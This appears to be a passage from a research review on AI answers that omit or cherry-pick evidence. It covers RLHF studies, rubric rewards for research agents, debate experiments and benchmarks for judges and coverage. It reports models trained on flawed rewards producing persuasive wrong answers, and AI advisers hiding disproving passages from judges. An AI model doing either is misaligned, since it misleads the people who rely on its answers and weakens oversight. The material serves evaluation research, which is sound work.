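In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reran part of it. They found that during training, both reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The models could therefore score whether the argument sounded good, but not whether it was right.

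The model that wrote the arguments received little of the story either, because the code cut off everything after the first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86% to 89% of cases it judged that they did not. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

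They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave both models the full story. They needed a model that could read longer texts, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%.

Chandna and colleagues' follow-up test doesn't support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but the choice of model or the prompts must also have contributed to the original pattern. The team did not have the computing budget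 to find out which.

They also did not repeat the study with human readers. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether those errors became more convincing. The critics accept that, in principle, training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how much this study reveals about ordinary training and argue that the reported effects are probably much too large.

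In a reply published with the critique, the original authors said they had built flawed rewards on purpose to imitate flawed human supervision, and had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They said they withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long article either. They added that shortening texts is common in widely used training software. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and that later papers had cited it as such.

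The critics' case seems stronger on that point, since few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it cannot answer. Withholding the story from the reward model is less artificial for cited answers, because GopherCite's reward model also judged quotations without the rest of the document. The shortened stories are harder to compare with a search assistant, which may have read the counter-evidence and left it out, because a model given only the opening of a story can't choose fairly between passages it never read. The study therefore shows that training with a reward model that lacks the relevant text can produce persuasive wrong answers, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary ratings produce cherry-picked ones.

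### Newer rewards for search agents and reports

Developers now often replace the rater's overall verdict with a rubric, a checklist of what a good report should contain. A language model scores the report against each item. This could solve part of the problem, because a checklist can include evidence that the report omits.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a research agent with a reward made up of four scores between 0 and 1:

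reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The format score checks the layout, and the searching score reaches its maximum after six uses of the search tools. For the citation score, the judging model compares each claim with the snippets the report cites for it. It scores support as 1, 0.5 or 0 and relevance as 1 or 0, then combines the two:

claim score = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

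A partly supported claim with a relevant citation scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. The average score across all claims makes up 60% of the citation score, and the rest depends on the number of citations and how the report presents them.

Suppose a report accurately cites only the favourable sleep trial. Its average claim score is 1, and accurately citing the four unfavourable trials as well would leave it at 1. Having five different citations instead of one would add about 0.01 to the agent's total reward, ignoring a small term for how evenly the citations are spread. The agent would gain the same 0.01 if it instead cited four more pages praising the supplement.

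Omitting a finding can lower the rubric score only if someone has listed that finding in the checklist. If the checklist has seven equally important items and one says that four of the five trials found no difference, leaving this out lowers the report's score by 0.5/7, or about 0.07.

The checklists come from documents gathered before the agent writes anything. A language model divides a topic into narrower and narrower questions and retrieves evidence for each. Its instructions require questions about risks or failures and about alternatives, so it has a good chance of finding counter-evidence. The process produces about 39 detailed questions per topic, but the model selects only five on average and writes about seven checklist items. Many of the other 34 questions may be redundant or unimportant, but the selection can also leave out an unfavourable finding, which then won't count towards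 the reward.

Some rewards count missing evidence only on the supporting side. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on puzzles with one correct answer and several clues. The agent gets credit for a clue if it names the people or things involved, cites pages that support the clue, and connects it to the final answer. The rubric score is the share of clues that pass all these checks. The total reward is

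reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × relative rubric score),

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and the relative score compares the attempt with the best of several attempts at the same question. A correct answer with half the rubric score of the best attempt gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets nothing.

This reward penalises an agent that guesses correctly without checking every clue, but it has no term for contrary evidence. That makes sense for puzzles, because the developers already know the answer and a wrong one earns no reward. It would make less sense for a contested medical question, where every supporting fact could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that their agents also did well on open-ended research tasks, where the correctness check is harder to apply.

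Other developers change the checklist during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) instructs its research agent to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence. According to Zhu and colleagues, it also updates the checklist using the agent's attempts and search results. If one attempt found an unfavourable trial, a new checklist item could in principle require later attempts to mention it. But the trial might never get onto the checklist if every attempt searched in the same one-sided way.

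*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model on people's preferences to write the checklists. Agents trained with these checklists scored better on a benchmark of research reports than agents trained with the alternatives tested. The model could learn the raters' oversights as well as their good judgement. If people comparing two reports on the sleep supplement didn't notice that both omitted the same four trials, their choice would give the model no reason to put those trials on the checklist.

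## Why do evaluators miss what was left out?

Evaluators miss omissions because nothing in an answer points to the evidence it lacks. They can check a quotation by reading one passage, but to find missing evidence they have to search through papers the answer never mentions. People who know they have heard only one side still lean towards it, and language models used as judges are much better at spotting a wrong statement than a missing one. Access to the full source helps both people and models, but they still miss some omissions.

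### What it costs to check

Suppose an answer cites ten papers and the candidate pool for its question contains 200. The table gives rough guesses at how long each check would take.

| Task | Papers | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each quotation with its passage | 10 | 2 | 20 minutes |
| Read the cited papers in full | 10 | 15 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Read the abstracts of the uncited papers | 190 | 1 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
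| Read the uncited papers that look relevant | 30 | 15 | 7 hours 30 minutes |

Checking for omissions (the last three tasks) takes about 13 hours, 40 times as long as checking the quotations. Somebody also has to assemble the pool first.

Reading only a sample saves time but often misses the problem. If four of the 190 uncited papers contradict the answer, an evaluator who reads 20 of the 190 at random finds at least one of the four with probability

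1 − (170 × 169 × 168 × 167) / (190 × 189 × 188 × 187) ≈ 36%.

The evaluator would find nothing wrong with a cherry-picked answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Searching for criticism should work better than random sampling, but it can miss papers for the same reasons the assistant's search did.

An evaluator who finds one contradicting paper can stop and report it, but one who finds none has to keep searching to be sure. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which studies lists of acceptable answers written by language models, argues that a reviewer can challenge a wrong item because it is on the list, but has to search for a missing one. No person or machine can confirm that an unknown set is complete without an exhaustive search or some guarantee of what an earlier search covered. A systematic review with a well-documented search comes close to providing that guarantee. Asking reviewers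 to suggest missing items can create new errors; one large model proposed more than five wrong additions per list.

### People who know they have heard one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people correct for evidence they know is one-sided. Students read about six legal disputes, such as a union representative's claim for false arrest against a drugstore chain. For each, they guessed how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read the background facts and both sides' arguments.

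Some of the students guessing had also read both sides. Others had read only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them with each case that the jurors had seen more. The arguments added no facts to the background, so these students could work out roughly what the other side would say. A later experiment repeated the test using two of the disputes, with actors playing the lawyers on videotape.

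| Average guess, out of 20 votes | Saw plaintiff's side | Saw both sides | Saw defendant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Videotaped arguments | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

People did not fully correct for the missing side. If they had, the three groups would have made similar guesses, but the two one-sided groups differed by 2.8 votes with written arguments and by 4.9 with videotaped ones. The bias was largest when both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments, as they often do on contested questions.

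People who saw one side were also slightly more confident. The researchers asked everyone for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. With written arguments, the average range was 10.4 votes wide for people who had seen one side and 11.1 for those who had seen both. The difference was similar with videotaped arguments. Yet the one-sided guesses were never more accurate on average, and were sometimes less accurate. One side's account is more coherent than two conflicting accounts, and people seem to treat coherence as a reason for confidence.

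In a fourth experiment, every participant saw only one side's arguments, but half first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Answering this question cut the gap between the guesses of people who saw opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, those who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. Brenner and colleagues infer that people go wrong mainly because they don't think about the other side, and less because they underrate it.

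The same prompt might help less with an AI answer. The students knew who was on the other side and had all the facts that side would use. Someone who reads about the one favourable sleep trial can't work out the results of the other four by thinking harder, although the prompt might lead them to search. The experiments also measured predictions of jurors' votes, and some students may have formed their own opinion from one side's arguments and assumed that the jurors would share it.

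Consumer researchers have found a similar weakness, which they call omission neglect. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues ran three experiments on why judgements based on limited information tend to be more extreme and confident than they should be. *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving when marketers deliberately withheld information. In Milgrom's model, by contrast, buyers assume that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which forces him to disclose.

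*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people are more likely to notice missing information when what they are judging is near rather than distant. A patient who has to decide about an operation tomorrow might therefore read an answer more critically than someone who is only curious.

### One adviser or two

More recent experiments come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. Researchers test debate against "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for an assigned answer. The consultancy results also show how a one-sided case affects judgement.

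Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judges could not read the story, but their advisers had. Most of the advisers were students from New York University's debate team. Advisers could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions. When a judge had only one adviser, that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

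Judges were right in 84% of debates but only 74% of sessions with a single adviser, even though single advisers showed them more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% in debates). Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the judges' mistakes with single advisers, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the adviser. Careful questioning did bring out the right passage in some sessions.

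The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of single-adviser sessions. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. In the single-adviser sessions, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. One-sided evidence seems to do less harm when the adviser presents it badly.

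Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used more persuasive AI advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system kept the version it rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no adviser, so hearing one side was still much better on average than hearing nothing.

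The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgements. In 74% of those with a single adviser, the judge could not extract key evidence. The judge was too trusting in only 14% and inattentive in 11%, so most of these mistakes did not come from carelessness. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. When an adviser produced no contrary evidence, the judge could hardly tell whether none existed or the adviser was hiding it, and readers of AI answers have the same difficulty.

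Khan and colleagues also found that a model acting as the judge became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. If training on human ratings makes a system more persuasive, its one-sided answers could become harder to judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a test closer to everyday use. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o acted as the adviser, citing sources the researchers had supplied. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser.

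That small change hides two large ones. Combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for different groups of sessions produces this table.

| Single adviser's position | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A one-sided case strongly swayed people toward whichever answer it supported. In 140 sessions, an adviser argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, and about half of these people changed their minds.

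The researchers made the adviser wrong half the time, whereas a good AI assistant should be wrong less often. If people responded to its answers in the same way, an adviser that was right in a share p of cases would leave them with an accuracy of

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

When p is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70.1% that people reached after debates. People could therefore do better on average with a reliable one-sided assistant than with a debate, but they would have little protection when the assistant was wrong.

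*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been a return towards that level.

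The table gives human judges' final accuracy in all four studies.

| Study | Adviser | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Four of the five comparisons favour debate by about ten percentage points, but Carro and colleagues cite earlier tests in which short debates about similar stories did not improve judges' accuracy. They also cite work in which debate was not consistently better than letting judges answer directly when the judges had all the information the debaters had.

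Debate gives judges both the missing evidence and a rebuttal of the first side, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews such experiments, mentions one with a "double consultancy", where the judge hears a separate adviser for each answer. Double consultancy was the strongest alternative to debate in that experiment, which suggests that simply hearing the other side provides part of the benefit.

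None of the four studies used an ordinary AI search product. Users of these products can open the links, search again or ask for the other side, whereas the judges of the science-fiction questions could not look anything up. But those judges knew that their adviser might be defending a wrong answer and questioned it accordingly, while people using AI search have less reason to be suspicious.

### Model judges and missing facts

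According to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), tests of research agents increasingly rely on language models to judge reports, citations and the evidence behind them. *DREAM* (2026) found that the usual evaluation methods closely check presentation and whether citations match their sentences, but seldom check facts against outside evidence. The judges also can't search for documents, although the agents they assess can. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that when the decisive evidence isn't in the text a judge is given, a judge limited to that text has to rely on what it learned in training. Such a judge would probably pass a report that looks fair but omits four trials.

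Model judges miss omissions even when they have the full source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes of medical consultations, which doctors increasingly use AI systems to draft. The team made 500 versions of accurate notes, each with one error. In 298 they removed a fact established in the consultation, and in 202 they added or altered something. A model judge then scored each version against the consultation transcript.

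The team tried eight versions of the judge, varying its instructions, its answer format and how many times they asked it. When the flawed note contained something false, the judges scored it below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flawed note left out a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%.

In practice a judge sees a single note rather than a pair. Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes, including some accurate ones. The two versions of the judge that had this instruction and answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the accurate notes. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check.

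The judges ran without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic, so these results may understate what models can do. A Google Gemini judge, which used some reasoning, caught about 20% of omissions in single notes and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of accurate notes. It was still far better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness outside medicine. Models received an original document and an edited copy and had to identify what had changed. They were good at finding inserted text, but Fox's team reports that their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when text was removed instead. Placeholders marking the gaps helped substantially, but nobody can add them to a real report without already knowing what it left out. *AbsenceBench* suggests that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate parts of a text to one another, has trouble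 representing something that isn't there.

A judge may also detect the counter-evidence but fail to act on it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four model judges the evidence for 150 claims that a fact-checking benchmark labels as having conflicting evidence. Xu gave the judges the option to answer "conflicting", explained it in detail and told them not to pick a side, but they still called 21% to 48% of the claims supported or refuted. When asked in a new conversation whether the evidence was mixed, two of the judges identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong.

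Some of these verdicts may be reasonable. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged N95 use by people with lung disease. A panel of three models called the claim refuted with 96% confidence, and many doctors might agree. Xu acknowledges that nobody has independently confirmed the benchmark's "conflicting" labels.

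### When evaluators notice omissions

Evaluators do much better when they can read the source. People with the full science-fiction stories and no time limit answered 89% of the harder questions correctly, about as well as Khan's judges did after hearing a debate and 11 points better than those judges did with a single adviser. The gap was much larger for model judges. A model that had read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 54% for model judges that heard only one adviser.

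Time matters as well. Most people who had only 45 seconds with a story got these questions wrong, partly because the researchers who built the test chose its hard questions for that result. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who had three minutes for a long passage, were closer to the hurried group.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows how much model judges depend on having the source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its search results did not give enough information. Given only this answer, the judge found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When also given the retrieved passages, it identified one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

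They also tested three judges on claims with known labels. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but the cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it.

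Kumar and colleagues also found that judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source caught 98% as many errors as they did with the whole text. Using such excerpts reduces the work of checking what an answer says, but it may not help much with omissions, because text chosen for its similarity to the answer's claims could easily leave out a finding that the answer never mentions.

In the test on medical notes, replacing one vague question with many specific ones helped more. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, without looking at the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. This caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate notes. A cheaper version did all of this in a single request, catching 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagging 6.2% of the accurate notes. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they did worst when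 the note repeated the missing fact under another heading.

The same method could work for a cited report if someone had already collected the relevant studies. The transcript contained every fact the judge needed, but a report on the sleep supplement comes with no such record. A judge that listed facts only from the report's own sources would also miss any trials the search had missed.

Human experts may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. Fox's team cite a 2025 study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and doctors reviewed them. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each. Their task differed from the model judges' task, so a direct comparison is uncertain.

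Warning a judge that its information is incomplete can help too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell when a newer document had replaced a cited one. The judges had the documents and a publisher's record of replacements. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the judges caught far fewer outdated citations than when they had only the documents, and they usually didn't mention the gap. They seem to have treated a missing entry as a sign that no replacement existed.

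When the researchers told the judges that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four did nearly as well as they had with the documents alone, although their false alarms also returned. The warning worked because these judges could consult the documents. Someone who has only a finished AI answer would have to find the other evidence first.

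## How can coverage and balance be measured?

Researchers can measure coverage by comparing an answer with an independently compiled list of findings, viewpoints or studies. On recent benchmarks of this kind, the best research agents covered about half of the listed items. Balance is harder to measure, because someone must also decide how much weight each side deserves. Checking only whether citations support their sentences does not measure coverage or balance.

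### Why perfect citation scores allow omissions

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two scores for the citations in an answer. A language model decides whether the cited passages imply each sentence of the answer.

citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support / all sentences

citation precision = useful citations / all citations

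A citation to a passage is useful if all the passages cited for the sentence together support it, and the passage either supports the sentence alone or is needed for the others to support it. Suppose a sentence cites three passages, and the second and third support it only together. If the first doesn't support it alone, that citation is superfluous and precision is 2/3.

In most search research, "recall" means the share of relevant material that a system found. Here it means the share of the answer that has support, so neither formula includes evidence the answer leaves out. The sleep answer scores 100% on both, and adding the four unfavourable trials would not change either score.

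Gao and colleagues scored coverage separately from citation quality because a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. One of their datasets contains questions with several correct answers, such as when the United States broke away from England (it declared independence in 1776 and signed the Treaty of Paris in 1783). When they had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, average citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% and citation precision from 72.5% to 81.6%. However, the share of the correct short answers that ChatGPT included did not improve (40.4% before and 40.2% after).

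### Checking each claim against each document

Some factual scores check answers against more than the cited passages but can also miss omitted counter-evidence. FActScore, a measure from 2023, splits an answer into small claims and reports the share that a collection of documents supports. One supporting document is enough for a claim to count, so "the drug works" would pass based on three favourable trials, even if the same collection contained nine unfavourable ones.

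ConflictScore, the method behind the earlier vaccination example, keeps the documents separate. Liu and colleagues describe three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. Two formulas turn the labels into scores, and lower is better for both.

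count score = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

ratio for one claim = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

The ratio score is the average of this ratio over all claims. In an example from the paper, an answer makes six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so its FActScore would be a perfect 1. Four of the claims also have contradicting documents, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38.

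The two scores need to be read together. If every document contradicts a claim, the documents don't conflict with one another, so the claim adds nothing to the count score even though its ratio is 1, the worst possible.

To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents, 1,280 of which had conflicting evidence. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real, and it flagged 90% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.93 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.94. Liu's team inspected 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the test data.

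About 81% of the test's examples are easier than a scientific dispute, because they come from datasets in which someone altered a fact or several people or places share a name. On contentious questions, Gemini detected 94% of the conflicts but wrongly reported a conflict in 16% of the cases without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly reported a conflict in 29% of those cases. These false-alarm rates are rough because only 79 of the contentious cases had no conflict.

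### Do instructions to be balanced help?

Liu and colleagues then used ConflictScore to grade three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious topics. The models received conflicting passages and one of three prompts: a plain request for a report, brief advice to hedge and consider all perspectives, or detailed rules for attributing claims and noting conflicts.

| Model | Count score, plain request | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
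|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions hardly changed the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's worse. This may partly be due to how ConflictScore counts claims. A model that follows the detailed rules might write "Study A found a benefit. Study B found none." A reader would see both sides, but ConflictScore may treat these as two separate claims and count each as contradicted by the other study. Liu and colleagues propose this explanation and call the results suggestive. Cattan's team, which judged whole answers, had found a much larger improvement when models had to classify the disagreement first.

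Models answered more accurately when told which conflicts ConflictScore had found. On a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the true option 84.9% of the time with search results alone, 86.8% with a general instruction to weigh the evidence, and 89.0% when it answered again after receiving the conflicts. Three other models that received the conflicts improved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points over search results alone. On questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and changed fewer than 4% of the right answers to wrong ones.

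### ConflictScore and the twelve trials

Liu and colleagues did not score the twelve-trial example, but the values in this table follow from their definition of the ratio.

| Claim | Trials the system retrieved | Supporting | Contradicting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | All twelve | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
| The drug works | The three favourable ones | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The drug does not work | All twelve | 9 | 3 | 0.25 |
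| Some trials found a benefit and others did not | All twelve | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the most serious problem for an auditor. ConflictScore checks an answer only against the retrieved documents, so if the search misses all nine unfavourable trials, the answer gets a perfect score instead of a bad one. Checking it against an independently collected pool of documents would restore the score of 0.75, but this requires building the pool and running more comparisons. Checking a report with 300 claims against a pool of 30 documents takes 9,000 comparisons.

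The vague claim in the last row also gets a perfect score, because each trial supports one half of it and partial support counts. Yet a reader would not learn from it that the trials split three to nine, and might reasonably assume an even split. The better-supported conclusion, that the drug does not work, scores worse because three trials contradict it. The count score does not distinguish between the two definite conclusions, since both have evidence on each side and so score 1.

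Even the perfect score for the vague claim depends on how the model splits the sentence. If it extracts "trials found a benefit" and "trials found no benefit" as separate claims and treats each trial as contradicting one of them, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.25, and the average is 0.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that how a model splits claims can affect the result this way.

### Recall of key points

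A more direct way to detect omissions is to score reports against a checklist, as some developers do in training. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its checklists from investigative articles written by experts. Its 132 tasks, in English and Chinese, have 9,430 checklist items, about 71 per task. A model extracted the items, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. A report gets credit for an item only if it contains the required fact or inference, and numbers must match explicitly.

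In the most recent comparison, *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), Meituan's LongCat team tested its own research agent and three commercial ones, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The figures are the percentages of checklist items that the reports satisfied.

| Research agent | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 41.8 | 51.3 | 84.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.0 | 52.3 | 87.0 |
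| Claude (Opus 5) | 44.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 |
| LongCat | 46.4 | 60.7 | 83.1 |

All four agents wrote well-presented reports that left out more than half of the expected facts. LongCat's lead is uncertain because its developers ran the comparison and did not establish that the differences were statistically significant. The low recall of all four is a more reliable finding, although an expert article contains plenty of detail that a good report could omit.

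In another checklist benchmark, *ResearchRubrics* (2025), experts write the criteria, including requirements that the user's request only implies. Its conference version reported that even leading agents met fewer than 68% of the criteria on average. In the LongCat comparison, Gemini scored 64.9%, Claude 72.9%, ChatGPT 74.2% and LongCat 79.8%. These scores also reward clear writing and following instructions, so they don't measure coverage alone.

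Expert lists take a long time to write. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, had Claude Opus 4.8 build them from Wikipedia instead. Starting from one article, it followed links up to three steps away and turned each link it kept into a question, asking whether the report covers the relationship between the two subjects. The benchmark has 144 tasks with about 306 such questions each. It scores breadth, meaning how many main directions a report covers, and depth, meaning how far it follows each one, then combines them:

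overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

Claude Opus 5 ranked first among 16 agents in October 2026, with an overall score of 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%. The structure of the score seems to matter, because when three experts rated 72 reports, their overall ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with this score but only 0.60 with the simple share of questions covered.

These percentages depend heavily on who writes the list. When the team had a different model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%. Three other models' scores also fell, but the ranking of the four didn't change. A coverage score is therefore better for comparing systems on the same list than for measuring how much of a subject a report covers.

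Key-point recall also treats counter-evidence like any other fact. If one of 71 equally weighted items is that nine of the twelve trials found no benefit, a report that omits it loses 1.4 percentage points of recall, the same as if it had omitted the drug's approval date. An auditor checking for cherry-picking could mark the items that count against the report's conclusion and calculate recall for those alone.

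### Coverage of perspectives

For questions of value, the list consists of viewpoints. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,209 people, chosen to resemble the US population, using 60 questions on politics and personal values. Participants wrote their own opinions, voted on one another's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

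coverage = views covered / all views

Participants in one study held six views on a gun control question. An illustrative answer represents two of them, one held by about 61% of participants and the other by about 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. If each view is weighted by the share of participants who hold it, coverage rises to 0.66. The unweighted measure counts all views equally, while weighting reduces the penalty for omitting rare ones.

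The eight models averaged 0.39 on the first version and 0.48 on the second. Counting a view as covered if any of the models had represented it raised the scores to only 0.69 and 0.77. The models, which include Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Participants rated how well an answer represented their opinions, which need not depend on whether it cited evidence.

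A model can raise its coverage by listing more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such measures, warns that this rewards listing views nobody has good reason to hold, and recommends checking that people actually support or can defend each one. A model that covers many views may also still not treat them evenly. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that models with higher coverage on the benchmark by Poole-Dayan's team tended to score somewhat lower for political neutrality.

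*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measures coverage against separate claims drawn from real online discussions. Models covered fewer of these claims once the user had revealed a belief. A fair audit should therefore test the same question with and without a hint of the user's belief.

Tests of cited answers rarely include anything similar. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) examined 36 datasets from RAG research and found only one that tests how well a system combines opinions. Two others, including the one by Chen and Choi, test whether a search retrieves different perspectives, but not whether the answer reports them.

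### Comparison with systematic reviews

For scientific questions, a systematic review supplies both a list of studies and a conclusion. For *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 422 published meta-analyses, reviews that usually combine study results statistically. They recorded each review's question, inclusion rules, included studies and conclusion. They then put the included articles in a collection of 140,585, alongside many similar articles the reviewers had not chosen.

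An AI system has to find the eligible articles, list them and write a report. The researchers removed the original review from the search results and tested several systems on 86 of the questions. They measured the share of the review's articles that each system retrieved, the share that its report listed, and whether its conclusion had the same direction as the review's (positive, negative or mixed).

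| System | Articles retrieved | Articles listed | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one search | 91.7% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1, one search | 91.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4, one search | 91.7% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4, screening articles one by one | 79.3% | 39.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in GPT-Researcher, an agent | 72.3% | 30.3% | 52.3% |

Most of the missing articles were lost after the search. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the articles that the reviewers had included, its reports still listed 48.0% of them. This may be partly because the model received only titles and abstracts, and some decisions about whether a study qualifies require the full text. Eight of those 86 reports listed no articles.

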